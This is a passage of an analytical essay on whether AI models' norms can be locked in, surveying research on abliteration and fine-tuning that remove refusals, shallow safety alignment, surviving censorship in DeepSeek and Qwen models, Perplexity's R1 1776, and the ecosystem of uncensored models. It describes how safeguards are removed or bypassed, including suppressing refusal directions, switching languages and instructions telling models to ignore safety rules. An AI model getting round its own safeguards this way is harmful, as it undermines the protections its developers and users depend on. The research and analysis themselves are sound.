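For the largest models, running the model afterwards costs more than removing its refusals. Kimi K2's weights take up more than 1.1 terabytes, which is more than many laptops can store, let alone run. GLM-5.3 also needs data-centre hardware. Even with eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, Dombrowski and colleagues could not use their toolkit on the 405-billion-parameter Llama. They had to fine-tune a compressed version separately, and could not test the effect of suppressing the model's refusal direction.

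The original model costs just as much to run as the modified one, so this expense is not really a price for escaping the norm. But few people choose between those two. The novelist's realistic alternative is a chatbot on a company's website, which costs her little or nothing and comes with the company's rules. To use a modified model of similar quality, she would have to rent powerful computers or find a business that hosts one. For the largest models, then, Premise 2 is true if it means that somebody can cheaply remove their refusals, but much less true if it means that everyone can cheaply use the modified model.

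The removal figures are also weak evidence of how good the answers are. Several of these teams counted refusals mainly by searching for stock phrases, so a model that rambled or got everything wrong would count as compliant. Arditi and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues both added a second model to judge whether answers were harmful, which helps. Hadetskyi and colleagues relied on 31 English phrase patterns and acknowledge that these could miss subtler refusals, so an answer that politely changed the subject might count as compliant.

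Where researchers have measured answer quality, the effect depends on the method of removal. Dombrowski and colleagues asked their Llama models a hundred harmless trivia questions and had another model rate the answers. Fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, though the loss was smaller in bigger models. Models with the refusal direction suppressed did about as well as the originals. The multiple-choice tests had shown no sign of the damage from fine-tuning, perhaps because picking the right letter is easier than writing a good reply. Unchanged scores on such tests, which most of these studies report, are therefore weak evidence that a modified model is as useful as the original.

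Answering trivia questions is very different from writing fiction. A model writing a story has to keep track of details, such as who is holding the knife, and make the reader care over several pages. A page of lifeless clichés about a stabbing would count as full compliance in these experiments, because none of them measured either ability.

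## What remains of a model's norms once refusals are gone?

A model can lose its refusals and keep other norms, which the objection to the fear of lock-in overlooks. Suppose the novelist downloads a modified model and it writes her murder scene. It describes the stabbing, but the narrator keeps stopping to condemn it. In the next chapter, her detective gives a balanced account of prison reform that she never asked for. When she asks how a pathologist in 1950 would have estimated the time of death, the model makes something up.

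Removing refusals has solved only one of her problems. The model still expresses values and opinions in the answers it gives, such as the detective's view of prisons, and it still has habits of tone and framing, such as the narrator's regret. Removing refusals can release knowledge the model already has, but it can't supply knowledge the model never acquired, perhaps because few people wrote about the subject or because the developer filtered it out of the training data as a safeguard.

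### Refusal has several parts

Even the refusals may not all disappear at once. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied eleven kinds of refusal in three chat models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some concerned harmful requests, such as help with a crime. In others, the model declined because the request was incomplete, the model lacked the ability, or the user had treated it as if it had a body. The researchers computed a separate refusal direction for each kind.

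The eleven directions differ, so refusals do not all work the same way inside the model. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few scored close to 0. Refusals on safety grounds resembled each other more than they resembled refusals about missing information or ability.

Yet strengthening almost any of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The manner of refusal varied with the direction, as one produced reminders that the model wasn't human and another produced moral disapproval. When Joad and colleagues broke the internal activity into smaller features, they found a core that all eleven kinds shared, plus many features that belonged to only one or a few.

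Suppressing the safety direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. A model "uncensored" this way might write a stabbing scene for a novelist but still tell her it has no hands when she asks how the knife feels to hold. On a pooled test of harmful requests and others that the models should decline, suppressing the same direction turned only 2% to 14% of refusals into answers, far fewer than the collapse on safety requests would suggest. Suppressing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds of request turned 70% to 87% of refusals into answers. The leftover refusals therefore seem to remain because the person removing refusals didn't target them, not because they depend on a part of the model that nobody can reach.

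Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, also found more than one refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues had calculated theirs from the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, whereas this team used an algorithm to search for any direction that controlled refusal. They found sets of directions at right angles to one another, and any blend of the directions in a set also controlled refusal. The blends in each set fill a cone with several dimensions. The team also found independent directions, meaning that suppressing one left the activity along the other unchanged.

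A model with several mechanisms for refusing may keep some refusals after a crude edit. But the search that revealed these mechanisms also found directions that removed refusals about as well as the standard one, with less damage. Damage was measured partly with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 before any edit, 52.8 with the standard direction suppressed and 56.7 with the new one. Across the seven models tested, the new method reduced the loss by 40% on average, which suggests that some of the changes that accompany the removal of refusals come from the imprecision of the edit.

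### Changes where there was nothing to refuse

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested a claim enthusiasts often make, that abliteration removes refusals and leaves everything else alone. It used a task that no model would decline. Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, each in its original and an abliterated version, bet on whether the shares of 60 Warsaw companies would rise or fall over the following week. All four models read the same analysts' notes and the same debate. The test covered 18 weeks, and each model made each bet five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions.

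The original models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Whether a share rises or falls in a given week is also close to a coin toss, so a steady difference between two versions of a model reflects inclination rather than skill.

The abliterated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. The market was mostly rising, but the gap also appeared in falling weeks. Fafuła had predicted this result before collecting the data. When asked to state the best case against their own decision, the abliterated versions of both models also wrote more and used fewer words of doubt, though Fafuła treats these two effects as exploratory. Words of doubt fell from about 3.5 per hundred to 1.3 in Qwen, and from 3.7 to 2.7 in Gemma. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in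 Gemma.

Fafuła argues against one possible defence of abliteration, that the edit merely revealed optimism the original models already had. Fafuła's reasons are that the task contained nothing to censor and that a general loosening should have raised confidence in both families. That is a good reply, but it doesn't exclude a simpler link between refusal and caution. Arditi and colleagues thought the refusal direction might represent something like "danger", and a model that represents danger more weakly could well bet on more shares going up.

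The evidence is narrow because it comes from one task, in Polish, with the models playing one role. The same maker produced both abliterated versions and has not fully published its procedure. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used other models by this maker in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, and describe them as lightly fine-tuned after abliteration to repair damage. Similar fine-tuning could have caused some of the new optimism.

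If the effect holds more widely, a modified model has dispositions that nobody chose. The developer didn't train it to be that optimistic, and the person who removed its refusals wasn't trying to change its outlook. This slightly reduces the developer's control over the model's norms, but it gives no control to users who want different ones. The novelist can't expect such an edit to remove the narrator's regret, and it might just as easily make all her endings happier.

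### Opinions that survive as answers

Political censorship in Chinese models is a useful test of whether a model's opinions remain after its refusals are removed, because researchers can check an answer about a historical event against the record. They have no similar way to check whether a story should make its murderer feel guilty.

Casademunt and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models sometimes refused and often stated falsehoods, but they occasionally answered correctly, so the knowledge was in the weights. The researchers then compared ways of getting true answers more often. The most reliable included training the models to be honest on unrelated subjects and having them continue a text instead of replying as an assistant. Suppressing the refusal direction was less reliable,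 and no method eliminated the false answers.

The team had picked questions that tended to produce false answers, and they expected that abliteration would easily have won on questions the models always refused. An edit aimed at refusals may leave a false statement about Tiananmen alone, because the model gives that opinion as an ordinary answer.

DeepSeek's R1 refused even less often. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,000 questions that R1 censored but that three American models did not consider unsafe. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases, for example that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times, and openly declined in the other 2.7%. Judging R1's norms by counting its refusals would have missed almost all of this censorship.

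The same norm was easy to bypass. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate articles on the same sensitive subjects. When they asked the questions in Farsi, the share of censored answers fell to 61%. DeepSeek's training seems to have taught R1 to give the official line in answer to direct questions, mostly in certain languages, without changing how it handled the subjects elsewhere.

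### A thin layer, or something deeper

On one account, R1's behaviour is typical, and safety training only superficially changes a model that otherwise keeps the norms of its pretraining data. On the other, some norms are more deeply embedded and would remain after refusals were removed.

The best-known evidence that safety training is a thin layer comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024). The study compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models and found that safety training had mainly changed the first few words of an answer. Llama 2's chat model began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The Llama base model gave harmful answers 69% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the researchers started its reply with an apology and a refusal, because it had already learned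 in pretraining how such a sentence normally continues.

Qi and colleagues also explain why safety training might change little beyond the opening of an answer. People who write example answers don't naturally write one that starts to help a burglar and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the rest of a harmful answer, so it is almost never penalised for one. When an answer had already begun to comply with a harmful request, the chat models often continued it.

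*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) makes a more general argument. It treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in less space. A model of limited size has to divide its capacity between everything it learns from, and the pretraining data gets most of it because it is much larger than the safety data. If someone then trains the model a little on something else, its fit to the safety data worsens faster than its fit to the pretraining data, by a factor of roughly the ratio of pretraining data to safety data. With a thousand times as much pretraining text as safety text, the model would lose what it learned from the safety text about a thousand times as fast as what it learned in pretraining.

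Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. Their proof relies on simplifying assumptions about how the data are distributed, but their experiments showed the same pattern. Under further training, the behaviour learned in fine-tuning declined quickly until the model was close to its pretrained state, then much more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. If that continues, removal should get easier as models improve, which would strengthen premise 2 of the objection.

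Even if safety training is a thin layer, removing it would not leave a model without norms. The base model has whatever tendencies its pretraining text had, and Joad and colleagues cite work showing that base models already refuse a fair number of requests. Abliteration also doesn't return a model fully to its base state. Fafuła's abliterated models still followed detailed instructions and filled in every form correctly, which a base model would be unlikely to do so reliably. They had kept most of what later training taught them. The novelist would probably still see the sameness of style that researchers found in Olmo 3's finished assistants, because suppressing a refusal direction does not undo the training that caused it.

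There is also evidence that safety norms can go deeper when developers train for it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training reduced the likelihood of each successive word of an unsafe answer. Introducing the material in stages produced about three times the total reduction of the standard method. Well into the answer, where Qi and colleagues had found little effect, the reduction was still 2.7 times as large. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signals distinguishing harmful from harmless text grow clearer as a harmful answer goes on, although they appear mainly at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. So a model may detect that it is writing something harmful and continue anyway. Joad and colleagues cite a study that found separate directions for detecting harm and for carrying out the refusal. Suppressing only the refusal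 direction would leave the harm-detection direction in place, where it might still affect the answer.

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested norms that developers had introduced during pretraining. The researchers used six versions of a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. One was trained on unfiltered text and another only on text that a classifier had rated safe. The other four added unsafe passages rewritten as cautionary or educational ones, then labels marking harmful material, then examples of refusals, and finally all of these together. The researchers gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, before and after suppressing a refusal direction.

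Before the edit, the version with rewritten passages but no labels or refusals declined more harmful requests than any other version, but it lost many of those refusals afterward. Filtering alone didn't protect the model either. Adding labels or example refusals to the rewritten passages made the edit less effective, and the version that combined all the methods still refused most harmful requests. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that a norm is harder to erase when several kinds of training have spread it through the model.

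That conclusion may be too strong. The researchers applied one simple edit to a very small model and did not try fine-tuning. Their edit also removed no refusals from Qwen3, but Fafuła's abliterated Qwen3 complied with most of a handful of sensitive requests, so the edit may have missed whatever produces the refusals. And the study counted refusals, so it can't show whether the six versions differed in opinions or tone.

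A better experiment would train two copies of one base model to have different norms. For instance, one might learn to treat violence in fiction as regrettable and the other to treat it as ordinary material for a story. The researchers would then remove the refusals from both and compare stories that neither copy would have declined to write. If safety training is a thin layer, the two should become more alike and move towards the base model. If the norms lie deeper, the narrators should still treat violence differently. Fafuła measured dispositions in this way, but compared each modified model only with the finished model it came from, so we can't tell from the results whether the change moved the model back towards its pretrained state or somewhere new.

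### Replacing a norm

Someone who dislikes a model's opinions has to replace them with others. In 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released *R1 1776*, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions that Chinese rules suppress. eWeek describes both models' answers to a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis, including the risk that China would retaliate with export bans or cyberattacks.

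Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and gathered 40,000 multilingual prompts that had triggered censored answers, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. The team then produced a factual answer, with reasoning, for each prompt, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. In The Decoder's article, Perplexity said little about where these answers came from, but reported that finding good ones was among the hardest parts of the work.

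The retraining met its own goals. Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than a thousand examples and reported that it was as good as R1 at mathematics and reasoning. Naseh and colleagues asked it their roughly 10,000 questions and found no censored answers.

Naseh and colleagues were less impressed by what R1 1776 said. They had found a way of prompting the original R1 that got past its censorship about 98% of the time, and they asked two OpenAI models to judge whether the resulting answers or R1 1776's were more accurate on 600 questions. One judge found the original more accurate in 62.5% of cases and the other in 58%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly called the dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader of the 1989 protests. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the judges were AI models and Naseh and colleagues were comparing Perplexity's method with their own. But the example shows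 how retraining can replace an official line with confident mistakes biased against it.

Naseh and colleagues also tested for bias by asking which model's answers were closer to those of a third OpenAI model that they treated as relatively neutral. The original R1 came out ahead again, with 70%. This is weak evidence about bias, since the test measures agreement with an American company's norms. It does show the difficulty of checking a replacement norm, which, unlike detecting a refusal, requires some standard of what the right answer would have been.

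Compressing a model can also bring back a norm that had been removed. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, examined a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. At full precision, it discussed the sensitive subjects freely. After compression, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, it refused ten groups of topics that the full version answered, including human rights and the Chinese political system. Perplexity was running the compressed version in its own service and had fixed the problem by April 2025.

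Retraining may have made only small changes to the weights, some of which were then lost to rounding. This would fit the thin-layer account, which applies to a replacement norm as much as to the original, because 40,000 examples are also very few compared with a pretraining dataset. However, Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter model, so compression may instead have strengthened a norm that was weak to begin with. Either way, a user who downloaded the compressed copy would have received refusals that its maker believed it had removed.

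### What replacement costs

Perplexity needed 40,000 worked answers, whereas a hundred or fewer examples had been enough to remove most of Llama 2's refusals in 2023. Perplexity's job was larger, since R1 has 671 billion parameters and the answers had to cover hundreds of subjects in several languages. Perplexity also had to provide correct answers, which people who remove refusals don't need to know because the model supplies them.

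A crude replacement can take very few examples, though. In another experiment, Naseh and colleagues mixed 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan into a thousand ordinary training examples for a small Qwen model. The retrained model gave censored answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan and did about as well as before on tests of mathematics and science. Ten examples of the official line produced censorship on 82% of the questions, and ten flat refusals produced it on 98.5%. Some of the censorship spread to other Chinese political subjects that the added examples hadn't covered. A fixed script is easy to teach because every answer is much the same. Perplexity had the harder task of teaching fair accounts of subjects that have little in common, such as Tiananmen and Taiwan's effect on chip shares.

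For large models the computing is expensive as well. Naseh and colleagues say that academic researchers can't afford to retrain a model of R1's size. Thomson Reuters, which adapts models for professional work, gives its costs in the *Thomson Technical Report*. It began with experiments on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B, and the final training run for its larger model cost less than $450,000. The whole development cost about $40 million, including staff and payments to experts, and most of that went on research and infrastructure the company can use again. Thomson Reuters was mainly adding skills, so giving a model new norms could cost a different amount. Still, the training run alone cost up to a hundred times the $4,400 that Anthropic spent on removing GLM-5.3's refusals.

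Premise 2 of the objection is therefore much stronger for refusals than for the rest of a model's norms. Once one team removes a model's refusals, everyone who wants fewer refusals can use the result. But to get rid of the novelist's regretful narrator, someone would have to collect scenes that handle violence the way she likes and train a model on them. Another crime writer might want a different narrator and so need other scenes.

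## How do modified models reach users, and how many are there?

The novelist doesn't have to edit a model herself, because others have already published thousands of modified ones. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs counted 3,471 originals that appeared between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies. It is much harder to find out how many people use them.

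### Counting the models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for English, Chinese and Japanese words that makers of modified models use to advertise them. It also collected everything that fifteen prolific makers had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results into original modified models, compressed copies, blends of several models, harmful training datasets and false alarms. False alarms made up 30% of the results. GPT-5 made a single pass and no person checked its labels, so its error rate is unknown. The search would also have missed modified models whose makers described them in other terms.

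Other counts are higher, partly because their definitions are broader. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models by tracing which models and training data each one came from. The count includes any model without working safeguards, even if its developer never added any. The most downloaded model on the list, with 20 million downloads, is an early base model that the French company Mistral released itself and that had no safety training to remove.

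Even a count of originals overstates how much choice there is. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* compares twelve modified versions of a single Google model. All of them supposedly remove the same safety training, so the novelist is choosing among twelve attempts at the same thing.

Models labelled "uncensored" still refuse some unsafe requests. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, gave fifty unsafe requests to twenty modified models and five ordinary ones. The modified models complied with 80% on average and the ordinary ones with 19%. Lin and colleagues, using their broader definition, found rates of 69% and 23%.

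### From maker to user

A modified model usually passes through several parties before it reaches users. The first is a producer, who removes the refusals from a developer's open-weight model. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published only one modified model.

A modified model can be awkward to run at home. Sokhansanj found that the most common size is about 8 billion parameters, which takes up nearly 16 gigabytes. A redistributor therefore compresses the model to run on an ordinary laptop and publishes the copy from a separate account. A registry then lists the model by name. The most important registry in the study belongs to Ollama, a free program for running models on a personal computer. A programmer then builds an application that fetches the model from the registry. The novelist may see only the application, perhaps a writing tool with a chat window, and never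 learn who modified the model.

Producers and redistributors are mostly different people. Only 24% of producers also redistribute, and 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinate. Redistributors can take any public model, and the largest account, mradermacher, also takes requests. It made 36% of the compressed copies, and the top three accounts made 52%. The third-largest belongs to a student in Cyprus who has converted more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary.

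Because of this chain, a modified model can survive the deletion of its first upload. By then, copies may exist in other accounts, on other websites, and on the computers of everyone who has downloaded it. On average, there are 2.4 compressed copies for every original, but the number varies widely. One producer, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, and other people made about 1,800 copies of them, or more than nine each. Everyone else's originals average about two copies each, so some obscure models may have none. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models on their list had also spread from Hugging Face to at least one of five other platforms.

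10a Labs argues that removing a major redistributor would reduce supply more than removing a producer, because so few accounts make most of the copies. The second-largest redistributor, Triangle104, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. They write that its 936 copies remain available elsewhere, but don't say how many they could still find. Even if every copy had disappeared, anyone could have made new ones from the originals, if those were still online. To remove a popular modified model entirely, each host would have to find the original and all the copies on its site, under its own content rules.

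This persistence strengthens the objection to the fear of lock-in, because a novelist who hasn't downloaded a popular modified model can probably still find a copy after the first upload is gone.

### After automation

In November 2025 a programmer released a free tool that automates the removal of refusals. Producers had published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months. Over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month, and the number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. 10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October, but the tool accounted for 55.5% of November's originals.

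The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of the 338 new originals a month in early 2026. That leaves more than 150 a month with no known link to the tool, still well above the old average. Some of their makers may have used it without saying so, since 21% of all originals came with no information about method. Production may also have been rising already, which a 22-month average would hide.

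The tool's author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, objects to a "very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable, according to the NPR story that WYSU carried. He also fears a different kind of lock-in. He told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever".

The increase in models did not immediately increase their use. 10a Labs also counted new applications on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The count rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, but growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before the tool existed. 10a Labs attributes the acceleration to Ollama's registry, which was maturing at the time. About 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their documentation, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

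The timing can't prove that the registry caused the growth, because open-weight models were also improving over the same months. It does suggest that programmers needed someone else to remove the refusals and put the modified models where they were easy to get, and were not waiting for removal to become easier.

### What people build

10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to a modified model. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and another 16% processed documents. The rest included coding tools, sexual role-play and storytelling.

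A language model also classified the applications by intent, again without a human check. It labelled 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards, and the other 75% as ambiguous. There was no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarises court records would count as ambiguous if it ran on a modified model.

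Human reviewers reached a different result on a smaller set. Two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues examined 229 GitHub applications and judged that most had benign purposes. They classed 14 (6%) as malicious, of which eleven were for "not safe for work" role-play and three for storytelling of the same kind. The two studies used different searches and definitions, so the figures of 25% and 6% don't establish how common malicious applications are. The results depend heavily on the definition. Lin and colleagues, for example, count adult storytelling as a malicious service, but others might consider it legitimate.

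Only sixteen of the applications 10a Labs found, about 1%, were for adult storytelling like hers, though a general chatbot could also write her murder scene. Most of the applications seem to have small followings. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, and all 1,643 applications together had about 11,600, an average of seven each.

### Paying for access

Few people can run the largest modified models at home, but companies have begun to rent out access to them. In August 2026 Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, launched a modified version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). Z.ai had released the original that same month. In October Abliteration added a cheaper model based on one from DeepSeek (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*). Customers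 send requests over the internet, as they would to a closed model, and the company applies a few rules of its own, such as refusing to describe child sexual abuse or self-harm.

Other businesses offer a wider choice. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* passes customers' requests to whichever of several hosts is available, and Featherless' *best uncensored ai models 2026* gives a total of 781 models under the company's "uncensored" filter. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one modified model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models. These counts come from different services, and the size of a company's catalogue is weak evidence of how many customers it has. But the novelist no longer needs to own the hardware to use a large modified model, and that need was one of the main practical obstacles to premise 2.

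Commercial services and volunteers also supply one another. Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, including mainstream closed ones. It commissioned a modified model from Eric Hartford, the programmer who argued that there is no single correct alignment. Volunteers then made 73 compressed copies of that model. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that use either the model or Venice's service. Venice charges 20 cents per million tokens (words or pieces of words) read by its own uncensored model, so having it read a whole novel would cost a few cents.

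Lin and colleagues found 52 websites running on models from their list, and about 70% of them charged through credits or subscriptions. Most offered sexual role-play. One, Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users and sold subscriptions for $19.99 to $99.99 a month. It had renamed its models, which hid where they came from, so its customers may have left one company's norms without knowing whose norms replaced them.

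### A few ready-made alternatives

The evidence suggests that users mostly don't spread out across many different sets of norms, although the thousands of modified models available would in principle let them. Hartford's Dolphin family alone powers 499 of the GitHub applications, or 30%. Of the 52 websites that Lin and colleagues studied, 18 offered the same model, MythoMax.

Dolphin seems to be popular as much for its convenience as for its behaviour. 10a Labs attributes its popularity mainly to Ollama's registry offering it by default, and secondarily to Hartford's large output. A programmer whose application needs a model that doesn't refuse can simply take Dolphin from the registry.

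In its published description of *Dolphin 3.0 R1 Mistral 24B*, Cognitive Computations promises users that "You are the one who decides the guidelines". Users who write detailed instructions may get different behaviour, but everyone who leaves the settings alone gets whatever the base model and Hartford's training produced.

A producer's share of applications can differ from its share of users. Huihui-ai's models power only 109 applications, far fewer than Dolphin's, but those applications have 4,264 stars, more than a third of the total. Even when a few accounts supply most downloads, users don't necessarily get models with the same norms. Sokhansanj found that five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads in his dataset, but such accounts often hold hundreds of models by different producers.

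Still, users can choose norms other than the original developer's, and anyone can add new ones without permission. But what most people adopt instead depends on the few alternatives that a registry or website shows them. This is a mild form of path dependence. If Ollama had listed a different model family first, many of the same applications might now run on that one.

### How many people use them?

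No one can count the users directly, because a model running on a laptop sends nothing back to its developer. Researchers have to rely on indirect measures, all of which have serious gaps.

Downloads from registries are one such measure. By December 2025 Ollama had recorded 3.5 million downloads of Dolphin 3, and by June 2026 it had recorded 1.3 million of an older Dolphin based on a Mistral model. These are large numbers for volunteer projects. But Ollama's summary describes Dolphin 3 as a general-purpose model for tasks such as coding and mathematics and doesn't mention refusals, so some people may have chosen it for those abilities.

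Another approach is to look for models that are running. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports on a search, made with the internet-scanning company Censys, for computers with Ollama open to the public internet. The search found 175,108 over 293 days, most often with models from the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families. At least 201 used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules.

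That is about one in 900, but it can't serve as an estimate of how common modified models are. The researchers could see only some of the instructions, and a modified model may not need instructions at all. They also grouped models by family, so a modified Llama would not be counted separately from other Llamas. People who leave their computers open to strangers may not be typical of those who run models at home.

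Sokhansanj provides the most useful comparison, between downloads of modified and ordinary models on the same website. By September 2025, the 8,608 modified-model repositories (pages that each hold a model's files) in his dataset together had about 43.1 million recorded downloads. One ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million.

Both figures count downloads, not people. Someone who runs a model on a new rented computer each day may download it each time, while a website can download a model once and serve thousands of customers. The total for modified models is also missing about a tenth of them, because Hugging Face had no figures for those, but it would have been raised by Sokhansanj's search term "roleplay", which would have caught some models whose makers hadn't removed any refusals. The data predate the automated tool and most of the hosted services described above.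 With those reservations, in the autumn of 2025 thousands of modified models together had only slightly more recorded downloads than a single popular model with its refusals intact.

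## Is a norm locked in if it can be changed but seldom is?

Modified models are cheap to make and easy to find, yet relatively few people seem to use them. Almost everyone else may be content with the norms they were given, or many may prefer other norms but haven't got round to changing them or don't know they can. Premise 1 of the objection doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it concerns only whether people who reject a norm can remove it without too much expense or difficulty.

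If a norm counts as locked in only when nobody who wants to change it can, the definition covers lock-in by impossibility but leaves out lock-in by default, in which change is possible but most people keep what they were given. Suppose AI models are trained not to describe violence in close detail. Lock-in by impossibility would mean that no novelist could get an AI to write a detailed stabbing. Under lock-in by default, a few hundred novelists might change the model and get the scene they wanted, while the rest used the less detailed scenes it wrote by default.

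### When nobody is able to change it

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, whose definition of lock-in MacAskill prefers, describe lock-in by impossibility in detail in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Human institutions drift because records of what their founders wanted are incomplete, and because the people who run them die and their successors want other things. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can, could remove both causes. Computers can copy a file exactly and repair damage to it, so a detailed record of someone's values could last as long as something maintained the copies. The record might itself be an AI system that shares those values and can judge cases its makers never foresaw. Other AI systems could run the institution, which could compare them with the stored original and replace any that had drifted.

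This would work only under demanding conditions. Developers would have to know how to make AI systems that reliably pursue the values they are given, and the institution would have to be able to defeat rivals, prevent rebellions and survive natural disasters. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same agenda for millions of years or more. They do not predict that this will happen.

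To remove a refusal, someone needs the weights, the chips to run them and the freedom to use the result. If one institution owned the data centres and forbade changes to its models, removable refusals would matter very little. The novelist might still have an old open-weight model on her laptop, and the removal methods would still work on it, until the laptop broke and she couldn't buy another that ran unapproved software. She would have no access to the models doing most of society's work.

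If safety training is shallow, a disloyal engineer at such an institution with access to the weights could remove a model's refusals for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. But the institution could detect the change by computing a short code from each file's contents and comparing it with the original's. The norm would last because of the guards on the hardware, even if the training was shallow.

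Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), economists who doubt most stories of lock-in, make an exception for coercion. In *Path Dependence*, they argue that in markets somebody can usually make money by fixing a bad outcome. They concede that this fails when a state or army controls what people produce, because the people who would gain from a change can't make an enforceable deal with their rulers. Under such control, bad arrangements "might have considerable permanence".

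No institution has that kind of control over AI today, and companies in several countries compete to release models. So for now the objection is right that the refusals of open-weight models are not locked in by being impossible to change. But a norm can be locked in by default without such an institution.

### How early users can tip a market

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a market of free and rational people can settle on one option partly by accident. In his model, two technologies compete, and each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. He developed the model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

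Suppose the technologies are two open-weight writing models of equal quality. One is reserved about violence and the other is frank. Half of all writers prefer each. They arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever model is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Popularity adds value because users write guides, report faults and build add-ons. With the numbers that Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, adapts from Arthur, the payoffs are:

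| | Value of the reserved model | Value of the frank model |
|---|---|---|
| Writer who prefers reserve | 10 + 0.1 for each existing user | 8 + 0.1 for each existing user |
| Writer who prefers frankness | 8 + 0.1 for each existing user | 10 + 0.1 for each existing user |

At first every writer chooses the model that suits her taste. Suppose that, by chance, 60 of the first 99 writers prefer reserve and 39 prefer frankness. The hundredth is our novelist, who prefers frankness. The frank model would give her 10 + 3.9 = 13.9 points and the reserved one 8 + 6.0 = 14.0, so she chooses the reserved model, as does every writer after her, whatever her taste. Once 199 writers have chosen, the reserved model would give a writer who prefers frankness 24.0 points, and the frank model would still give her 13.9.

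In general, if a writer's preference is worth p points to her and each extra user adds r, she picks the rival model once it is more than p/r users ahead. Here that is 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 users. As *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses, until one model is more than 20 users ahead. Each model begins with an even chance of taking the whole market. A ten-user lead raises the leader's chance to about three in four.

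The subsidy needed to reverse the outcome also depends on timing. A subsidy worth slightly more than 0.1 points would have kept the novelist with the frank model, but a hundred writers later it would have to exceed 10.1 points. Arthur concludes that small subsidies have no effect once a market has locked in, and that large ones might drive out the leader and lock in its rival.

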